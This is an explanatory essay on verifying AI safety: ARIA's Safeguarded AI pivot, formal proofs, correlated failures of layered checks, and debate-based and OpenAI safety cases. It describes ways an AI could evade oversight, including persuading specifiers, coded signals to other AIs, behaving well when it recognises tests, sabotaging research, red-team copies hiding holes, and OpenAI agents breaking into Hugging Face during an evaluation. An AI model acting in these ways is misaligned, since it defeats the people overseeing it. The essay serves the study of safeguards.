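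The programme also had a political aim. ARIA hoped working examples would build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

### Why ARIA changed course

In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA stopped choosing a team for the machine-learning work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought they would soon have many of the abilities the programme had meant to develop. Ammann, who has since succeeded him as director, reports that the £18 million set aside for this work went to tools instead.

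Later events support this decision for software. A year afterwards, agents built on one of Google's Gemini models wrote the proofs about Signal's encryption without help from a specialised ARIA system. That success is much weaker evidence about whether general-purpose AI can write accurate models of a power grid.

The decision also removed a safeguard. Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested that the AI system writing the proofs should learn only mathematics and computer science and interact only with a proof checker, so that it would know little about the outside world and have few ways to influence it. A general model has no such limits. The checker will still reject its false proofs, but the same model may also help people write the specification, where a mistake or a deliberate omission is much harder to detect.

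ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems but let the existing ones finish. According to Ammann's programme page, the projects were meant to show a much less risky way to deploy AI than open-ended chat. This plan assumed that developers might not make the most dangerous models openly available, and the programme concluded that events had disproved this assumption. In a May 2026 thesis, Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers is now less likely to come in time.

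A gatekeeper protects a power grid from the AI system behind the gate, but not from a criminal who uses another model to attack the grid's computers. The programme has changed its priorities as well as its schedule, and now puts more weight on protecting computers from such attacks. It therefore first seeks proofs about software that an AI system might attack, and only later proofs about what an AI system does when it controls something.

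#### The new plan

The tools are meant to let many AI agents write models, specifications and proofs together. Ammann describes a shared language for different kinds of mathematical model and a database that can reject a claim unless it has a valid proof. If an agent tried to record that the payment gate never overpays, the database would check the proof before storing the claim, so that other agents could safely rely on it. If a proposed certificate failed, the database would keep the counterexample for the next attempt.

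People do more in this plan than its title suggests. The programme is funding ways for a small team to audit the specifications and assumptions behind a much larger body of AI-written work. Ammann leaves open how much AI systems can help, because that still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. The plan is meant to work without blindly trusting them, but an agent that writes misleading explanations would slow the auditors down even if it could not get a false proof accepted.

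A proof must also apply to the version of the system that is running. If a software company proves that version 3 of its payment gate is safe and then installs version 4, the proof is still valid for version 3 but no longer protects the customer. Ammann lists this among the programme's unsolved problems, along with how to let outsiders check a proof without revealing confidential details.

Dalrymple favoured a verified firewall as the first demonstration. It would protect the internet connections between critical systems such as water plants and air traffic control. The programme invited proposals until 1 July 2026. Some teams would build and verify security-critical components, and others would attack them. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

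### Scalable formal oversight

*The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* (2026) proposes a research agenda focused on software. Its premise is that AI models will become very useful but may remain misaligned, so people need a way to audit the models' work that doesn't depend on the models' intentions. People would specify what a program must do, and AI systems would write both the program and a proof that it meets the specification. The agenda shares the idea behind AlphaProof Code, but is designed for the possibility that the AI writing the proof might be hostile.

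The agenda lists three gaps in its approach. The program might meet its specification and still be dangerous in a way the specification doesn't cover. The AI system might find a fault in the verifier. And many tasks that matter for safety don't involve writing code, so formal methods may not help much with them.

Researchers have begun work on the second gap by feeding Lean many generated inputs to try to make it accept a false statement. They can then report any faults they find before an AI agent exploits them. This search cannot show that no faults remain, but it resembles what a hostile agent would do.

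Another project collected 54,000 property-based tests from public code. Each test checks a general property on random inputs. For the payment gate, a test might run 100 random sequences of payments and check that P never exceeds O. Programmers have already written down in these tests what their code should do, so collaborators are turning the tests into theorems for AI systems to prove. A theorem would cover every sequence, but it would apply to a simplified model of the code rather than the code itself.

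Specification remains the largest obstacle. The agenda describes it as exceedingly difficult even for experts and states that "nobody has even remotely solved this". Its author doubts that the whole approach can work without better specification tools. The author also shares a reader's worry that the research could make misaligned agents better programmers, but expects AI to surpass people at software engineering within about two years anyway. That forecast makes the research more urgent but doesn't resolve the worry.

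### Whether a world model can cover the worst harms

These designs are feasible mainly in closed, well-understood settings, such as a chemical plant. But proponents say they are necessary because of AI systems that will talk to people, do research and act almost anywhere, and nobody has a reliable model of those settings.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that engineers could soon build a DNA-making machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A biosafety board, for instance, would list the allowed sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine never makes anything else. This would block new pathogens, but also useful new sequences, because neither would be on the list. They also propose a more ambitious system to assess new sequences, but it needs a model of how molecules cause disease.

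They have three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that the model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model leads to a weaker guarantee instead of a false one. This works for the customer who may or may not pay, but less well when people can do many things. If the model allows a clerk to do anything, including giving the agent the bank's password, the verifier cannot prove any plan safe. If the model assumes that clerks never share passwords, the proof depends on that assumption.

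Another reply is that an AI system can only be dangerous in the way people fear if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But people may not be able to read and audit a model that exists inside a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that models of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy against readability, and that a model with both would amount to an artificial general intelligence.

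Their best reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. If the company relies on testing, it assumes that next month's invoices will resemble the test cases, and it may never have written that down. A regulator or a supplier can challenge an explicit assumption. The danger is that people will hear "proved safe" and forget that the proof depends on the assumptions.

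Dalrymple and colleagues use the history of bridges to argue for the value of theory. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison suits a power grid because engineers understand its physics, but no comparably strong theory exists for a system that mainly affects people by talking to them.

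### Whether the people can be persuaded

All these designs leave the final decisions about the specification to people, so an AI system that can persuade them could get a harmful action approved without fooling the proof checker. If it helps to write the payment rule, it might convince the finance manager that a limit on new bank accounts would only annoy suppliers. The verifier would then approve payments to a thief's new account because they would satisfy the rule.

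One defence is to limit what the system can communicate. Suppose the company asks for the cheapest delivery route and requires a proof that no other route is as cheap. The system can only give the one correct answer or refuse, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,024 routes were equally cheap, its choice among them could convey ten bits, enough for a short coded signal to another AI system.

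This defence doesn't apply to drafting a specification, where persuasion matters most, because drafting has no single correct answer. Tools that show people counterexamples help only if the untrusted system doesn't choose which ones they see. Persuasion would be harder, though still possible, if several people audited the rule separately, ideally including some who would lose money if it were wrong, such as the suppliers.

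### What has been built

Critics also complain that no one has convincingly demonstrated the ambitious versions of these designs. Supporters replied in early 2025 that the Guaranteed Safe AI paper was less than a year old and that projects such as ARIA's would test its ideas. The proofs about Signal are a substantial answer to this criticism for software, but ARIA has since cancelled the round of projects that was supposed to provide one for AI systems that control physical processes.

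Verified software had withstood attack before AI systems could write the proofs. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme in which formally verified components, including the core of an operating system, held up under sustained attack on real machines, one of them a manned helicopter. HACMS showed that such proofs can protect a physical machine from hackers, but it did not test whether they can keep an advanced AI system safe when that system controls the machine.

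| Part of the design | What exists | What exists only as a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Lean and similar programs, in regular use | A checker shown to withstand every attack by an advanced AI system |
| Proofs written by AI | Millions of lines about real software | Proofs about what a general AI agent does in an open environment |
| World model | Models of processors, simple machines and some industrial processes | Auditable models of people or whole economies that could support a guarantee |
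| Specification | Rules for limited properties, such as a cap on payments | A general rule against causing harm |
| Gatekeeper | Gates and shields for narrow tasks | A gatekeeper for all the work of an advanced AI system |
| Cautious prediction of harm | Theory, and ways to approximate the probabilities | A predictor whose limit is known to hold in everyday use |

Getting from an existing tool to a usable world model takes a lot of work, as the supply-chain team in ARIA's programme shows. According to Ammann's programme page, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the medicine supply chain and built a library of mathematical models of what they do. By mid-2026 it was working with companies to build and test AI tools based on those models.

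## Whether the checks fail together and how their evidence adds up

A harmful action gets through only if every check misses it. How often that happens depends on how much the checks' misses overlap, which nobody can work out from the individual miss rates alone. A developer also has to combine very different kinds of evidence, such as proofs, test results and expert opinions, to decide whether a system is safe enough.

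The available measurements, which come from only a few settings, suggest that checks of different kinds fail together less often than checks of the same kind. The main tool for combining different kinds of evidence is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A proof can settle part of such an argument, but in the most detailed example for AI alignment, nobody yet knows how to prove several of the most doubtful parts.

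### How often two checks miss the same harm

Suppose two checks each miss a share p of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, they both miss p² of them. If they miss exactly the same actions, they both miss p. The correlation φ measures where a pair lies between these two cases, with 0 for independent misses and 1 for identical ones. The share that both miss is

p² + φ × p(1 − p)

If a clerk and an AI judge each miss 10% of harmful payments and their misses are independent, 1% get past both. Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of φ = 0.41 between the errors of people and a model, and at that level 4.7% get past both. At φ = 0.60, which they measured between two models, 6.4% do. A second check therefore cuts the losses by about half at the lower correlation and about a third at the higher one, compared with nine-tenths if the misses were independent.

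Adding a flawless proof that rules out 40% of the possible harms would remove 40% of the harms that get past the other checks, provided the proof's coverage is unrelated to what those checks miss. If the clerk and the judge would have caught all the harms it covers, the proof would not reduce the number that get through.

| Correlation between clerk and judge | Both miss | With the proof, if its coverage is unrelated | With the proof, if it covers only harms the others catch |
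|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 0.41 | 4.7% | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| 0.60 | 6.4% | 3.8% | 6.4% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |

The payment gate may be close to the case in the table's last column. It stops overpayments, which a clerk could also spot by comparing two numbers, and lets through the forged invoice that the other checks also miss. The table is only an illustration, because the 10% and 40% are invented and the two measured correlations come from tasks chosen partly for their difficulty.

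### Why separate checks miss the same cases

Two checks can be correlated even if neither influences the other, because some cases are hard for both. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies Eckhardt and Lee's model of this to AI systems that write, defend and attack software. Suppose two checks work separately on every invoice. 80% of forged invoices are crude, and each check misses 2% of them, while 20% are skilful, and each check misses 42%. Each check then misses 10% of forgeries overall, but both miss 0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.42², or about 3.6%, rather than the 1% expected if their misses were uncorrelated.

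Checks can also fail together because they share origins. Ghanem points out that two companies may license the same model or train on the same public text, although safety standards often treat a different team or company as evidence of independence. Research Ghanem cites found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If that continues, adding another AI judge will help less with each generation of models.

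A company can measure how much an agent and its judge fail together by comparing two miss rates. If the judge misses 10% of errors that somebody else planted but 20% of the agent's own errors, the ratio is two, meaning the judge misses the agent's errors twice as often as it would if the two failed independently. The ratio can also be below one, since people can deliberately choose checks that are good at different cases.

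#### Programs written separately

Knight and Leveson ran the classic experiment on this in 1986. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) recounts how 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and did not talk to one another. In a million random tests, the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

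Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 planned programs, 48 passed an initial screen of 200 tests. At least two of these 48 failed together on 429 of the million main tests. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 115 tests. Using different languages did not prevent shared failures. In 146 pairs, the programs were written in different languages and each failed at least one test. In 81 of those pairs, both programs failed exactly the same tests.

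Many of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The specification requires checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three. For points at (−5, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, although a circle of radius 5 can contain them. A proof would expose this mistake unless the formal specification contained it too.

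Redundancy still reduced failures in the study by Ron and colleagues, from an average of 387 per million tests for single programs to 131 for groups of three that voted. They call this strong evidence for the method. However, one program caused more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173, so much of the gain came from outvoting that program. If the programs had failed independently, the average group of three would have failed less than once in the million tests.

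Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that 7 of 560 agent actions that should have been blocked got past both a rule-based check and an AI judge, close to the number expected if the two checks failed independently. When the checks were two AI judges with similar individual miss rates, 29 got past both.

#### Seven alignment techniques

No comparable measurements exist for whole alignment techniques facing a dangerous system, and getting them by waiting for failures would be dangerous. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai therefore reasoned about which conditions would make each technique fail. They considered RLHF, AI feedback, debate, iterated amplification and three other techniques. Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker supervisor's labels to train a stronger model. Representation engineering finds and changes patterns inside a network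 that correspond to ideas such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat |
|---|---|
| Developers won't pay the cost of the technique | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI; debate unclear |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in a sudden jump | RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
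| Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned | RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering; iterated amplification unclear |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI and iterated amplification unclear |
| Training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave broadly | RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
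| Good behaviour in training generalises badly | All except Scientist AI |

Two of the "unclear" entries for iterated amplification reflect a contradiction in the paper. Its table rules out deception and collusion for this technique, but according to its text, both could occur.

RLHF and AI feedback, which developers already use together, share five of the seven failure conditions. Debate and representation engineering clearly share only one, bad generalisation, so Dung and Mai recommend studying whether they can be combined. The techniques with the fewest weaknesses tend to cost the most, so companies are less likely to use them.

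They also argue that a less reliable technique can be worth more if it fails in different cases. Suppose the company already has one AI judge that misses 10% of harms. By the formula, adding a second judge with the same miss rate and a correlation of 0.60 with the first would leave 6.4% of harms undetected, while adding an independent check that misses 40% would leave only 4%.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They record whether a condition could make a technique fail but don't estimate how likely the condition is, so nobody can use their analysis to calculate the correlation between failures. They also leave out formal verification.

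### How a safety case joins unlike evidence

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced AI systems use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument, including that a system cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from causing one, and that it is trustworthy.

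The author starts with one claim about the whole system and splits it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence. Every step has assumptions, and the author also lists defeaters, possible facts that would undermine the evidence. For the invoice agent, the top claim might be that the company will lose no more than £10,000 to bad payments next month. It could rest on three sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Confidence |
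|---|---|---|---|
| No order is overpaid | Proof about the gate | The agent has no other route to the bank | 99% |
| Few forged invoices get through | Tests of the judge and clerk | Next month's forgeries resemble the test cases | 90% |
| Purchase orders are genuine | An audit of past orders | No employee has begun creating false ones since | 80% |

If all three must hold and the doubts are independent, confidence in the top claim is 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 71%. If the doubts are not independent, it could be anywhere from 69% to 80%. It is 69% if no two sub-claims ever fail together, because the chances of failure then add up to 31%, and 80% if the other sub-claims fail only when the purchase orders are also false.

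Overlap is therefore harmless, or even helpful, among claims in a safety case that must all be true. But it weakens the combined support from two arguments for the same claim, either of which would be enough, just as it weakens two checks. If each argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1% if the flaws are independent and 4.7% if their correlation is 0.41.

#### What a proof of one part adds

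A proof of one sub-claim raises confidence in the whole case by removing the doubt about that sub-claim. If the company had no proof and thought the gate had a 50% chance of working, its confidence in the top claim would be 36%. The proof raises that to 71%. Even complete certainty about the gate would then add less than one point, because the other doubts limit the total to 72%. An audit that raised confidence in the purchase orders from 80% to 90% would add nine points.

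The 99% is confidence that the theorem's assumptions hold for the company's real system, not confidence in the theorem itself.

These percentages look more exact than they are, because most would come from somebody's judgement. Anthropic writes in its sketches of safety cases that mathematically guaranteeing an AI system's safety in the real world is probably infeasible. It still wants a clear argument that others can check, ideally with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

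*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a different criticism, that safety cases for AI alignment have moved too far from the practice they borrow from. In established industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. AI researchers have mostly presented it as a justification once development is over. An engineer who wrote the invoice agent's case the day before launch could only report the 80%, but one who started early might notice that false purchase orders were the weakest point and have a second employee approve each one.

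### A safety case based on debate

The UK AI Security Institute has published a worked outline for a much more capable system. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI company that uses a somewhat superhuman agent for AI research. They examine the danger of sabotage, such as faked data or misleading experiments.

The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It gets a question, does one or two weeks of human work in perhaps 12 hours, and sends back a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. A version of the model trained to check papers debates the result several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. Training through debate is meant to make the agent honest, and this training continues while the agent is in use.

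The case has four main claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, meaning that neither could do much better by playing differently.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays below a limit, ε, while the agent is in use.
4. An agent that is wrong that often cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues then break these down and say what evidence each part would need.

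| What has to be true | Planned evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Good debaters can exist with realistic computing power | A proof | Unclear for the debate protocol they had in mind |
| The model is not avoiding strategies that would earn high rewards | Guarantees about what it explored in training | Nobody knows how to get them |
| Avoiding such strategies is the main way training could fail | None | Left blank, as "mostly a hunch" |
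| A debate gives nearly the same answer as examining every argument | A proof | Arguments whose flaws neither debater can find |
| Small errors in the parts do not change the answer | None | Left blank |
| Human judges are not consistently wrong | Trial debates | Biases that nobody knows about |
| Sabotage needs more bad actions than the agent can take | Analysis of possible attacks, and a calculation | Different runs might coordinate |

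The proofs would cover the debate game, while the blanks and missing methods mostly concern how real training and questions behave. Without a guarantee that small errors leave the answer unchanged, the system might still be safe but less useful, because the protocol gives no answer when an argument is too unstable.

The calculation behind the fourth claim also depends on whether errors are correlated. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, 1% of all its actions are bad, and sabotage needs 30 bad actions. If the errors are independent, a run has about ten, and the chance of reaching 30 is less than one in a million. But the average would also be 1% if a third of runs had 30 bad actions each and the rest had none. Buhl and colleagues try to make it harder for the agent to coordinate its bad actions by resetting the data centre, though they acknowledge that copies of one model might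 coordinate without communicating.

A deceptive model could undermine several parts at once. It might avoid revealing strategies in training, and if a related model stood in for the human judges, that model might misrepresent their views to help the deceptive one. Multiplying the confidence in each part could then be misleading, because a reader might count the same evidence that the model isn't deceptive several times.

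Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is not strong with current techniques. It also works only where a few mistakes cannot do much harm, because continued training corrects an agent only after it has made an error. They suggest adding separate arguments based on tests of behaviour and studies of the model's internals. How much these would add depends on whether a deceptive model could defeat them too.

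### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's proposal is about an earlier stage. In July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. On 28 September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as a goal, because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

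According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines have three main parts. Alignment training should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, and both agents and people should review the training data. Containment should keep the model inside its test environment. Monitoring should detect harmful actions and keep records that nobody can alter. Developers should also track how often a model recognises it is being tested and set a level at which training stops. The guidelines do not cover how the model is used after training.

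These parts are layered, so a harmful act has to get past all of them. They could still fail together if a model learned to behave well whenever it recognized a likely test. It would then look aligned, make no attempt to break containment and give the monitors nothing to report. The proposed limit on test recognition is meant to prevent this, but it works only for recognition that developers can detect.

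IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. Those in charge of training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If an urgent safety alert went unanswered for too long, training would pause automatically.

Having several reviewers adds little if they all rely on the same misleading summary. Giving each reviewer the underlying evidence would help. Adding an outside reviewer would also help, since the current reviewers are all managers at the company that wants to finish the run.

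OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of containment. It helps if these testers are similar to the model they stand in for, because they should find the same holes, but that similarity becomes dangerous if they deliberately leave a hole unreported.

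By 1 December OpenAI wanted other companies to do something similar. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that companies would have to show adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a shared capability threshold. The proposal does not specify who would enforce this. OpenAI also suggests measuring capability partly by how well a model predicts text, but outsiders cannot verify the figures it has published for its own models.

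### When AI writes or reviews the safety case

A safety case for an advanced system may draw on millions of transcripts and a lot of technical evidence, so developers have good reason to let AI systems help write it. A proof checker can check any formal proofs, whoever wrote them, but most of the case has no such check. Somebody has to choose the sub-claims, decide which test results to include and think of the defeaters.

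The most dangerous error may be an omission. If a model drafted the invoice agent's case and left out the claim about genuine purchase orders, everything in the draft could be true and the gate's proof would still be valid. The stated confidence would rise from 71% to 89% because the weakest claim was missing. Buhl and colleagues guard against this by adding claims that the list of dangers is complete and requiring evidence for those claims, such as expert analysis and attempts to find further problems.

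A second model could review the draft, but it might overlook the same danger as the writer. Suppose the writer leaves a serious flaw in 20% of its cases, and the reviewer misses 10% of the flaws people plant in sample cases. If the two models failed independently, 2% of cases would end up with an undetected flaw. If the reviewer misses 25% of the writer's own flaws, the figure is 5%. Ghanem proposes this kind of comparison for software security, and says nobody has yet directly tested the hypothesis that AI systems in all three roles there fail together.

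People can lose their independent judgment too, as raters did when they saw an AI fact-checker's verdict. A manager could guard against this by writing down the main dangers before opening the draft, then checking which ones it leaves out. Ghanem would also leave it to people to decide what the system is required to do, take responsibility for the outcome, and stop the system when every automated check might be compromised.

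Planted flaws can test a reviewer only on the kinds of flaws people have thought of. Measuring how often the reviewer misses the writer's own flaws also requires finding those flaws another way, such as through an independent investigation or an accident.
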